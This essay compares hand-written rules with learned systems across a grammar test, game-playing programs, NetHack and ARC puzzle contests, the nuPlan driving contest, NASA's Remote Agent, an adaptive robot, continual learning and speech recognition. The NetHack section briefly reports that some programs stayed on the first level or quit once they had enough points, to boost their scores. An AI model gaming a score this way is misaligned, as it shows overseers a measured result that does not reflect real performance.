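This experiment shows how well one language model from 2024, which had already learned from trillions of words, could apply rules that it read. It can't show that a rule-based translation program must fail, because nobody wrote one. The book was also a poor test of teaching by rules, because its author wrote it to describe the language to linguists. A textbook for beginners might have helped more.

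The task made a difference too. Aycock and colleagues asked the model to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with some words in the wrong order. They gave it a short summary of the language's grammatical features, such as word order, instead of the long explanations. The model's accuracy was up to 3 points higher with the summary than with the book's example sentences, and up to 8 points higher than with the whole book.

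## Games and competitions between hand-written and learned programs

Hand-written and learned game-playing programs have competed under the same rules since the 1950s. Their matches provide a record of direct comparisons because programmers regularly write rival programs to beat each other, whereas organisations seldom build two systems for the same job.

### Search and evaluation

Most programs for games like chess and checkers have two parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries possible moves, then the opponent's possible replies, and so on. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead two moves for each side produces about 35^4, or 1.5 million, positions. No program can search from the opening to the end of a chess game, so the search stops at some depth and the evaluation scores each position reached. A very simple evaluation counts the pieces, with a pawn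 worth 1 and a queen worth 9. The program then uses the minimax method to work back from the scores to a move. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by Turing.

In a chess program, search and evaluation can substitute for each other. Suppose a queen can take a pawn that another pawn protects. A program that counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9 scores the capture as +1 if it looks one move ahead, but as −8 if it looks two moves ahead, far enough to include the recapture. An evaluation that checked whether the pawn was protected could reject the capture after looking only one move ahead.

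### Samuel, Deep Blue and the end of checkers

Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, learned part of how it evaluated positions. Samuel wrote a list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre of the board. The program learned how much weight to give each feature, but it could not invent new ones. It scored a position immediately, scored it again after looking several moves ahead, and adjusted the weights to bring the first score closer to the second. Samuel reported that after eight to ten hours of play, the program played better than he did.

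Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, relied much more on knowledge that people had put in. Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, notes that it examined roughly 200 million positions a second at its peak, but also evaluated them using about 8,000 features. For example, a rook got a bonus for being on a column that no pawn blocked. Deep Blue's builders refined this rule to give about half the bonus if the blocking pawn could capture an enemy pawn, since such a pawn only half blocks the column. This refinement was critical in the second game of the match.

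Nielsen's description of Deep Blue as a hybrid fits its 8,000 features better than the computer scientist Rich Sutton's view that it was a win for computing power over human knowledge. Many of those features came from experts' analysis of games that Deep Blue's predecessors had lost. Like the hand-written tagger in the word-class experiment, Deep Blue had rules that people wrote after studying data.

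In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer's team announced a proof by computer search that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They had worked backwards from the end of the game, calculating the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. They then searched forward from the opening until they reached these positions. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, but the proof needed only about 10^14, because it could ignore positions that arise only after bad moves. A program that follows the proof has learned nothing from data, yet it can never lose from the normal starting position.

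So hand-written rules suffice for perfect checkers, even in practice. The same method would not work for chess, which has vastly more positions.

### Learning from the rules alone

This approach failed for much longer in Go. Plaat recalls that Go programs had been stuck at strong amateur level for years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more deeply and skips others. Its networks first learned from games between people.

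AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, used no human games. Its programmers wrote in the rules, the tree search and the training procedure. Its network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and a prediction of who will win. The program plays against itself, using a search guided by both outputs to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the network to give higher probabilities to the moves the search rated highest and to predict the results more accurately. A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better examples to learn from. AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat the best existing programs at all three.

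These results show that learning can work in a game like Go without people supplying any strategy. Supplying some might still help, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by the programmer David Wu, tested whether it does. Wu's program, KataGo, learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did, but Wu added some knowledge of Go. For example, KataGo's network received information about which groups of stones were close to capture, and it was also trained to predict who would own each part of the board at the end.

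Wu then trained versions of KataGo that each lacked one ingredient. The extra information and the extra predictions each cut the computation needed to reach a given strength by more than a third. KataGo needed about one-fiftieth of the computation used by a comparable reproduction of AlphaZero, though much of this saving came from improvements that had nothing to do with Go. Built-in knowledge therefore reduced the experience the program needed, as the mathematics of inductive bias would suggest.

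When learning becomes the better choice also depends on computing power. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that an AlphaZero-style program built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

### Stockfish

Stockfish, a free chess program developed by volunteers, replaced its hand-written evaluation with a learned one in stages. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with a formula that experts had written, based on factors such as pawn structure and king safety. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network, of a type first used in shogi. Moving a piece changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update its last calculation instead of starting again. This made the network fast enough for a search that examines millions of positions a second.

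The developers measured a gain of more than 80 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system. A player rated 80 points higher than an opponent should score about 61% in a long match. That is a large improvement for a program that was already one of the strongest in the world. They kept the old formula for lopsided positions until 2023, when they deleted it.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation also helped train the networks that replaced it, because the early ones learned to match scores that Stockfish had computed by searching ahead.

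People still write Stockfish's search by hand, including the rules for which moves to look at first, which to examine less deeply and which to skip. When somebody proposes a change, volunteers' computers play thousands of games between the old and new versions, and the developers keep the change only if the results are good enough. So even the hand-written search depends a lot on experience, although no program learned it.

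### NetHack in 2021

Hand-written programs did much better in NetHack, a single-player computer game from 1987. To win, the player must fetch an amulet from a dungeon of around 50 levels and escape, which players call ascending. The game generates a new dungeon each time, it has hundreds of types of monsters and objects, and death is permanent.

*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest with 483 entrants and separate prizes for neural and symbolic programs. The organisers ran each final submission through 4,096 games with different starting characters. Since no program won the game, they ranked the entries by median score.

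Symbolic programs took the top three places in the NetHack competition. The best, AutoAscend, had a median score of about 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural category, and its best single game scored five times as much as that entry's best. This comparison overstates how well learning did, because the neural winner, RAPH, used a trained network only for fighting. Its builders wrote the rules for eating, exploring, managing equipment and choosing between these activities. This may be why Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) put the symbolic lead at more than fourfold in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*.

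AutoAscend's builders could write down what a sensible player does. Their program ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full, ate stored rations if it was hungry and had no corpses, and prayed if it was about to faint and had not prayed in the last 500 turns. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and stopped fighting to heal in an emergency.

A network learning NetHack from scratch has to discover useful habits by pressing keys. One action may take several key presses, and its benefit may come thousands of steps later. The organisers also saw no obvious way to give a learning program the advice on the NetHack wiki. The best purely neural entry, from Kakao Brain, trained each of its sets of weights for 10 billion steps and still lost to programs written by people who knew the game.

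Even the winning program played poorly. Its median score of 5,300 was only a little above a beginner's, while human games that end in ascension average about 7 million. Learned programs were also improving quickly, and the best neural median was almost five times that of the organisers' 2020 baseline. Piterbarg and colleagues later trained networks on a large set of games played by AutoAscend, which raised the median score of fully neural programs trained only on recordings by 127%. They still found that making the networks bigger would not close the gap.

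### Language models play NetHack

Unlike the neural entries of 2021, language models are trained on a great deal of text about NetHack, but for some time this helped them little. *BALROG* (2024), a set of game-based tests, measures progress in NetHack by the chance that a human player who had got equally far would go on to win. The best language model of 2024 averaged below 2%.

In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) hand-wrote 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster, and let 14 language models call them instead of choosing every key press. Average progress rose from 0.69% to 1.98%, and the cost of a game fell by 86% because ordinary code did the repetitive work. The skills also helped models learn. With the same amount of further training, two small models gained about seven times as many dungeon levels with the skills as without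 them.

In one game, a guard wanted GPT-5 to drop its gold, which none of the skills could do. GPT-5 could also press single keys in this version, so it dropped the gold that way, walked out and went back to using the skills.

Newer models got much further. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a log of everything that had happened, which it could search by writing code. Its best first game reached 25.7%. When it played five games in the same dungeon and kept the log between them, its best attempt averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. Its best single game reached 40.8%.

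On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. In *An LLM Beat NetHack*, Kenny (2026) believes this was the first recorded ascension by a language-model agent. Astra wrote its own interface to the game, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files for its memory. Kenny neither wrote nor read the code, despite having expected in January that a person would have to build the interface with great care. Astra could also consult reference material, including the game's source code.

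A single win as a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, is a different test from the median result over 4,096 games with many different characters. Still, none of the hand-written entries in 2021 came close to winning, and their programmers could also read the wiki. NetHack had been the strongest evidence for hand-written rules, but it now favours a learned system that writes its own rules.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of rule-writing by keeping each model's weights fixed and letting it write notes and programs between games, so that experience could change only what it had written. Over 40 rounds of NetHack, Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. After its character died when the model used raw key presses to pray, the model wrote a rule to pray only through its own control program.

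One Claude Fable 5 agent in the same study wrote a chess engine, with search and evaluation, and fixed it after losses. In the harder of two chess settings, Fable 5's score against a deliberately weakened Stockfish rose from 37.5% to about 73%. Other models hardly improved, and GPT-5.6 Sol got worse at NetHack, so a model that can write rules from experience does not necessarily write good ones.

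### The nuPlan driving contest

Hand-written rules also won a contest in driving, where most researchers expected learning to do better. The nuPlan simulator uses 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In each test, a planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses a path and speed, controls a simulated car for 15 seconds. The planner loses points for crashing, leaving the road, speeding or making too little progress.

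Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the planner with which they beat 24 other teams in 2023. They started from a formula more than twenty years old, the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration as

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s\**/*s*)²].

Here *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* the current speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the distance to the car in front and *s\** the desired safety gap. People choose the exponent δ. If δ is 4, a car at half its target speed on an empty road accelerates at 1 − 1/16, or about 94%, of the maximum. When the distance to the car in front shrinks to the safety gap, the last term reaches 1 and the car stops accelerating.

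This formula, which only follows the middle of a lane, scored 77 out of 100 in simulated traffic that reacts to the car. The best learned planner that Dauner and colleagues tested scored 72. They improved the formula by running it with five target speeds and three positions across the lane, giving 15 possible paths. The planner predicts that every other vehicle will keep its present speed and direction, simulates each path for four seconds and picks the one that scores best. If even that path leads to a predicted crash within two seconds, the planner brakes. This version scored 92.

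The winning entry contained a neural network, but it had no effect on the driving, because it adjusted the planned path only beyond the first two seconds and the simulator's steering used only those first two seconds. The network could still affect the third of the contest score that depended on predicting where the human driver had gone over the next eight seconds. When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the whole path, the driving score fell from 92 to 58.

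Learned planners have since almost caught up with rule-based ones. The rule-based scores in this comparison come from *FlowDrive* (2025) and the learned ones from *G2DP* (2026). In the "replayed" tests, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

| Planner | Standard, replayed traffic | Standard, reacting traffic | Hard, replayed traffic | Hard, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
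| Rule-based (2023 winner's driving rules) | 92.8 | 92.1 | 65.1 | 75.2 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 89.9 | 82.8 | 76.0 | 69.2 |
| Flow Planner (learned) | 90.4 | 83.3 | 76.5 | 70.4 |

The rules still win three of the four tests. The exception is hard scenes with replayed traffic, and that result needs some caution because the makers of the hard set chose scenes on which the 2023 planner had done badly. *RAD-LAD* (2026) similarly says that such tests partly reflect that planner's design. It presents RAD, a newer rule-based planner that can change its route as it goes and does significantly better than the 2023 rules.

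The tests with reacting traffic are biased in the other direction, because their simulated cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, the same formula the 2023 planner is built on. When *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced these cars with more realistic traffic, the rule-based planners' scores fell.

The strongest planners on nuPlan now combine hand-written rules with learning. According to *Mosaic* (2026), adding a rule-based component substantially improves learned planners. The learned part is useful partly because the 2023 rules cannot change lanes, which makes them too cautious. The planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses those rules until all 15 paths score zero, then hands control to a trained network.

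All the nuPlan scores come from tests that give the planner perfect knowledge of the road and every nearby vehicle. A real car has to detect these through cameras and other sensors, which is now done mainly by learned systems. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) replaces the learned planners in sensor-based driving systems with textbook planners. This sometimes improves the driving, but the car still needs learned perception.

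### What a contest rewards

Outsiders run most of these contests and give everyone the same games, which removes some of the doubts raised when builders test their own systems. Both sides can also enter their best work, whereas laboratory comparisons often set one group's carefully built system against another group's system on default settings. But a contest measures only what its score counts. In the NetHack challenge, several programs of both kinds stayed on the first dungeon level, where weak characters survive longer, or quit once they had enough points. The nuPlan winner chose among its 15 paths with a scoring rule that closely resembled the official one, which other drivers might not use to judge a car.

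Games also offer almost unlimited practice. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f, a programmer working alone, used AlphaZero's approach to train a program for the card game *Slay the Spire* on a desktop computer. The program played 13.8 million games in about a month, then won 90 out of 100 at a high difficulty setting. A person playing eight one-hour games a day would need about 4,700 years to get that much practice. A program learning to drive real cars or treat real patients can't fail millions of times unless it can practise in a good enough simulation.

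The builders of a game program also know in advance what kinds of situations it can face, because the rules of a game such as Go don't change during a match. Puzzle tests such as Chollet's ARC try to remove this advantage by giving each program tasks that its builders have not seen.

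## Tests with conditions the builders did not foresee

A hand-written program can handle situations its author did not think of. If a road closes in the morning, a satnav works out another route, although nobody prepared it for that closure. This is a counterexample to the common argument that only a machine that can learn can cope with anything new.

A system can adapt by changing its weights, its record of what has happened, or only the plan it computes from knowledge it already had. A satnav routing around a closed road, for example, needs a new plan and one new fact about the road. Novelty tests usually produce only a score, so finding out what changed requires examining each system.

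### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019, alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second without a mistake.

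Every puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles used for official scores are secret. Solving a puzzle requires no prior knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Two people who tried an early secret set scored 97% and 98%.

Builders can't write in the rule of a puzzle they haven't seen, so the solver has to get it from the examples. By design, then, ARC requires learning in this limited sense, as does the game with two levers. But it doesn't require training, and the early winners had none. According to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, had 42 hand-written grid operations and tried combinations of up to four until one reproduced the examples. The computation needed grows quickly with longer chains, because 42 operations make about 3.1 million chains of four and 131 million chains of five.

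*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no neural network scored above 1% in the earlier contest, and that the language model GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. Trained systems overtook the search programs only in 2024. The scores below come from different secret puzzle sets and very different computing budgets, so small differences between them mean little.

| System | What changes for each puzzle | Score on the original ARC |
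|---|---|---|
| 2020 winner | Program built from hand-written operations | 20% |
| Best later search of this kind | Program built from hand-written operations | 40% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | Only the text it is reading | 5% |
| GPT-4o, writing thousands of programs | Program in Python | 43% |
| 2024 prize winner | Weights | 53.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | Its written reasoning | 75.7% |

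The 2024 ARC Prize winner used test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the program briefly trains its network on that puzzle's examples and on altered copies of them, so the weights differ slightly for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues found that no language model that answered directly with fixed weights scored above 11%, which made changing the weights seem necessary. A few weeks later, o3 did better by reasoning at length before it answered. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a score of 87.5% for a version of o3 that used 172 times as much computation.

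GPT-4o scored far higher when it proposed programs and an ordinary computer checked them against the examples. Its weights were the same in both tests, so further training does not explain the difference.

In March 2025 the organisers released ARC-AGI-2, a harder version whose puzzles usually combine two or more rules. The winning score that year was 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's entry reached 91.25% in the 2026 contest, and that three other teams also passed the 85% target.

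*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes AlexNot, a 2026 hand-written search program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time on each. Combined with the 2025 winner's network, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes CompressARC, which by contrast relies on learning. It is a tiny network that starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of the original evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. So programs can solve some new puzzles with almost no learned knowledge or almost no written knowledge, but the high scores all came from systems with a great deal of prior training.

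Training on similar puzzles may have made the ARC puzzles less new to the models than they look. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, possibly millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of the colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Each secret puzzle still had its own rule, but the builders could prepare for puzzles of that kind. Chollet had wanted to prevent developers from "buying" skill with data in this way.

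### Learning from the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from its prompt, the text it receives, while its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, made it famous. GPT-3 added two three-digit numbers correctly 34.2% of the time without examples, and 80.4% of the time with some solved sums in the prompt.

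A language model can handle text that was not in its training data because it computes each next word from its weights and all the text so far. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues identified one mechanism for this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Some parts of the network find an earlier appearance of the current word and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has introduced "Mrs Tolvane", a surname that was not in the training data, these parts help the model to write "Tolvane" after the next "Mrs".

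In-context learning is learning from data because the examples change the model's behaviour, but the change lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model can see.

Models may also learn less from the examples in a prompt than they appear to. Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones and found that performance on classification tasks barely fell (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022). The models seem to have used the examples mainly to recognise a task they already knew. However, Wei and colleagues reported in 2023 that larger models will follow examples whose labels are systematically swapped, calling praise "negative" and complaints "positive". Those models were taking the rule from the prompt even though it contradicted their training.

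### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests this with longer tasks. It consists of small games on a 64 × 64 grid, and players are not told the rules or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on what the player worked out in earlier ones. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need when they first play the game, so a system that tries everything scores poorly. The ARC Prize Foundation found that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems at the time scored below 1%.

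Much of the later improvement came from letting models keep information from earlier moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) tested GPT-5.6 with its earlier reasoning kept between moves and old material condensed when the record grew too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

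Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with no change to its weights, though part of the gain came from replaying the worst games at a higher setting and keeping the better result. The public games are open to anyone, but the next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% in September on the semi-private set, which is not publicly available. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported that score, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It too wrote down the game's mechanics as logical rules.

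Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its full reasoning between moves and 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. The gap persists in the December results that Faisal reports.

| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |

Among smaller systems that run offline on limited hardware, the contest winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competing system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any reusable code to files. Its weights are not trained on the test games.

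### A spacecraft with a written model

Astra had to discover the rules it planned with, but engineers often already know the rules of a machine because they built it. In May 1999 NASA gave a program called Remote Agent control of Deep Space 1, a probe tens of millions of kilometres from Earth. Remote Agent's hand-written model of the spacecraft listed its components, the states each could be in, including broken ones, and how those states would affect the sensors. One part of the program made plans, another carried them out and a third, called Livingstone, diagnosed faults.

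Livingstone compared the sensor readings with the model's predictions. When they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain the readings. For example, suppose the spacecraft tries to fire a thruster, but the pressure sensor shows nothing and the spacecraft doesn't turn. A stuck valve would explain both observations. A failed sensor would explain only the missing pressure reading, even if sensors fail 1 time in 100 and valves stick only 1 time in 1,000. Both faults together would also explain both observations, but their probability is only 1 in 100,000, so Livingstone would diagnose a stuck valve.

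Ground controllers simulated several faults. Remote Agent restarted an unresponsive electronics unit, ignored a sensor giving false readings and, when a thruster stuck shut, switched to a way of steering that didn't need it. Nobody had trained it on these events or written a separate rule for each. It did record that the thruster had failed and behaved differently afterwards, so it learned about as much as the two-lever program does. But it could only diagnose faults that the engineers had listed.

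Remote Agent's most serious real problem came during the experiment, when its software froze because two of its processes were each waiting for the other. This had not happened in testing. Remote Agent had a model of the spacecraft but no model of its own code, so people on Earth had to find the cause.

### A robot with a broken leg

A list of every way a walking robot could be damaged might be very long. The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) needed no such list, because it searched for a gait that still worked instead of diagnosing the damage.

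Before the robot was damaged, a computer simulated it and searched for the fastest gait of each kind, where the kind was set by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. With five possible values for each of six legs, there are 5^6 = 15,625 kinds, and the search found working gaits for about 13,000 of them.

After damage, such as a missing leg, the robot tries the gait with the highest predicted speed and measures how fast it actually moves. If the gait does badly, the program lowers its prediction for that gait and, by smaller amounts, for similar ones, so the next gait tried is usually quite different. The search stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. For instance, if one gait has reached 20 centimetres a second and no other is predicted to exceed 22, the robot keeps that gait. The robot usually recovered in under two minutes.

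The robot was learning, because it updated its predictions from experience. It learned quickly because the simulation had already narrowed an enormous number of possible leg movements to 13,000 sensible candidates. People wrote the simulation's physics and the procedure for choosing trials by hand. A robot starting from nothing would have needed far more attempts, which might have broken another leg.

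### The dispute over learning on the job

Neither Astra nor Cully's robot had to remember anything for long. In 2025 and 2026 researchers argued about whether today's language models lack something essential because their weights stop changing once people start using them. These researchers all think machines need to learn, but they disagree about when the learning has to happen.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Rich Sutton argued that AI was running out of useful human data and that agents should learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world. Their example of the potential was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more by practising with a proof checker. Sutton went further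 in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September. He said that language models imitate what people say, have no goals in the outside world, and so get no feedback from it that could show they were wrong.

Patel agreed that the missing ability matters. He had compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try, with only written notes on what the previous students did wrong. No one would learn to play that way. But he rejected Sutton's view that imitation is a dead end, arguing that a model trained on text can then learn from experience much faster than one that starts from nothing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied that animals don't start from nothing either, and that training on text does for models roughly what evolution does for animals.

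The ARC-AGI-3 results weaken Sutton's case a good deal. A model with fixed weights learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and it found its mistakes by acting and seeing what happened. Models can also use written records to carry experience from one attempt to the next, as GPT-5.6 did with its log in NetHack, though not every model benefits from its notes.

Patel's saxophone argument holds up better. An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person about twenty minutes at most, while a new employee keeps improving for years. Notes also work for facts and procedures that someone can state, but not for tacit knowledge. A longer memory might make up for this, since a model can consult the raw record as well as a summary of it, but we can't learn whether it does from a twenty-minute test.

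### Keeping old skills while adding new ones

Developers could keep training a model while people use it, but networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones. McCloskey and Cohen showed this in 1989 with a small network that learned sums involving 1, such as 4 + 1. When they then taught it the sums involving 2, it soon lost the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights store everything the network has learned.

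Work on continual learning, which means learning new things in sequence without losing the old, has produced several partial remedies. The simplest is to mix old examples with the new ones, which works well but means keeping the old data and training on it again. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried protecting the weights that matter most to earlier tasks. Training normally reduces a measure of error on the new task, and they added a penalty to it:

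total = error on new task + (λ/2) × Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

Here θᵢ\* is the value of a weight after the old task, θᵢ is its value now, and *F*ᵢ is an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. λ sets how strongly to protect old skills. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.05 if *F*ᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 if *F*ᵢ is 0.1, so the network learns the new task mostly by changing weights that matter little to the old one. One network learned ten Atari games in turn this way, though it did not play them as well as ten separate networks would have.

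Networks can also lose much of their ability to learn. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Sutton and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model. Continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units to new random values largely fixed the problem.

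The biggest practical success comes from the coding tool Cursor. In 2025 its makers reported that several times a day they retrain the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on whether users accepted its earlier suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. So deployed models can learn from their users, at least when feedback is plentiful and arrives in seconds. However, the model learns what suits users in general, not how a particular company does things.

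### What a written model can cover

A hand-written model can handle situations that its author never imagined, as long as they are new combinations of things the author described. A spacecraft with 50 components, each of which can be in three states, has about 7 × 10^23 possible conditions, but an engineer has to describe only the 50 components and how they connect. A planner can also search for a way to reach new goals, provided the model can express them. AlexNot's results suggest that this ability extends to some puzzles that people would call creative.

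A hand-written model can't supply a fact its author left out or got wrong. Engineers can include an "unknown fault" category, which lets the machine notice that its model has failed and shut down safely, but not work out what to do instead. The missing information has to come from the world. Sometimes a person can find it and type it in, as engineers on Earth did when Remote Agent's software froze, but a robot alone on a hillside with a broken leg has to experiment for itself.

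The procedure for experimenting can still be hand-written, as it was for Cully's robot. How much the machine must learn depends on how far its builders could narrow down the possibilities beforehand, which is hardest when the world keeps changing in response to the machine. People who send junk mail, for example, reword it as soon as a filter starts catching it. A filter made of written rules can keep up only if its staff do the learning, by studying the new messages and rewriting the rules.

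## Speech, translation and vision: why three fields moved from rules to data

Speech recognition, translation and the identification of objects in photographs all moved from written rules to learning, even though programs in these fields, unlike junk-mail filters, do not face opponents trying to beat them.

### Speech recognition

In 1952 AT&T's Bell Labs had a machine, Audrey, that recognised spoken digits by matching them against stored patterns. Green (2026), reviewing Xiaochang Li's *Divination Engines*, a history of how computers came to process language, describes how the Bell Labs research director J. R. Pierce helped turn the field away from pattern matching. According to *Between Signal and Symbol* (2019), Pierce called in 1969 for a suspension of all speech recognition research, insisting that computers could solve the problem only once they had linguistic expertise comparable to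 a native speaker's.

In 1971 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand whole spoken sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, misunderstanding fewer than 10% of them. The teams wrote knowledge of grammar, pronunciation and the topic of conversation into their systems by hand. Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goal in 1976, misunderstanding 5% of its test sentences. BBN's system misunderstood 56%, but its task was harder because about 196 words could come next at each point, compared with 33 for Harpy.

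Harpy's builders merged their hand-written grammar and pronunciations into a single network of about 15,000 states. The program searched for the path through this network that best matched the sound, dropping unpromising paths as it went.

At around the same time, a group at IBM decided to do without linguistic knowledge. Their program chose the sequence of words for which

P(sound | words) × P(words)

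is largest. The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say those words at all. Suppose a recording fits "wreck a nice beach" slightly better than "recognise speech", with probabilities of 0.0003 and 0.0002. If people say "recognise speech" once in a million phrases and "wreck a nice beach" once in a hundred million, the products favour "recognise speech" by about 67 to 1.

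IBM estimated both factors from data. It modelled the sound with a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a series of hidden states, each with some probability of producing a given sound and of moving on to the next state. Training adjusts these probabilities to make the recorded speech as likely as possible. *Signal Symbol Measure Model*, from the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, quotes the group's maxim, "There's no data like more data". But people still wrote the pronunciation dictionary and chose how to measure the sound.

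In 1988 Kai-Fu Lee's Sphinx, also from Carnegie Mellon, used hidden Markov models to recognise speech from people whose voices were not in its training data, again with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It got 71% of words right with no information about which words follow which, 94% with a list of permitted word pairs, and 96% when the list also included each pair's probability. Pierce was right that a recogniser needs information about language, but a table of word pairs supplied most of what this task needed.

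Neural networks then replaced part of the statistical system. On a standard test of recorded telephone conversations, the older method got 23.6% of words wrong after training on 309 hours of speech. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used a deep neural network, one with many layers, to estimate the sound probabilities, and cut the error rate to 16.1% with the same training data. The older method still got 17.1% of words wrong after training on about 2,000 hours. In 2016 Microsoft reached an error rate of 5.9%, the same as professional transcribers. IBM then measured a rate of 5.1% for more careful transcribers, which Microsoft matched in 2017.

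Later systems also removed the pronunciation dictionary. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, learned to turn sound directly into text from 680,000 hours of audio. In 2026 no hand-written system competes seriously with learned ones in general speech recognition, and people hold spoken conversations with chatbots. Learned systems still struggle with background noise, overlapping voices and languages with few recordings, but these are also hard to write rules for.

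### Translation

Rules lasted much longer in translation. Pierce also chaired a committee that found little use for machine translation, and its 1966 report led the US government to cut funding for the field. Systran, a company founded two years later, used large dictionaries and hand-written rules to analyse a sentence and rebuild it in another language. The US Air Force used its program to translate Russian from 1970, and the European Commission began using it in 1976.

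In the late 1980s, IBM's speech researchers applied their formula to translating French, which, according to Green, none of them spoke. Their system, Candide, learned from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both French and English. It had no dictionary, so it had to work out from these texts which words correspond.

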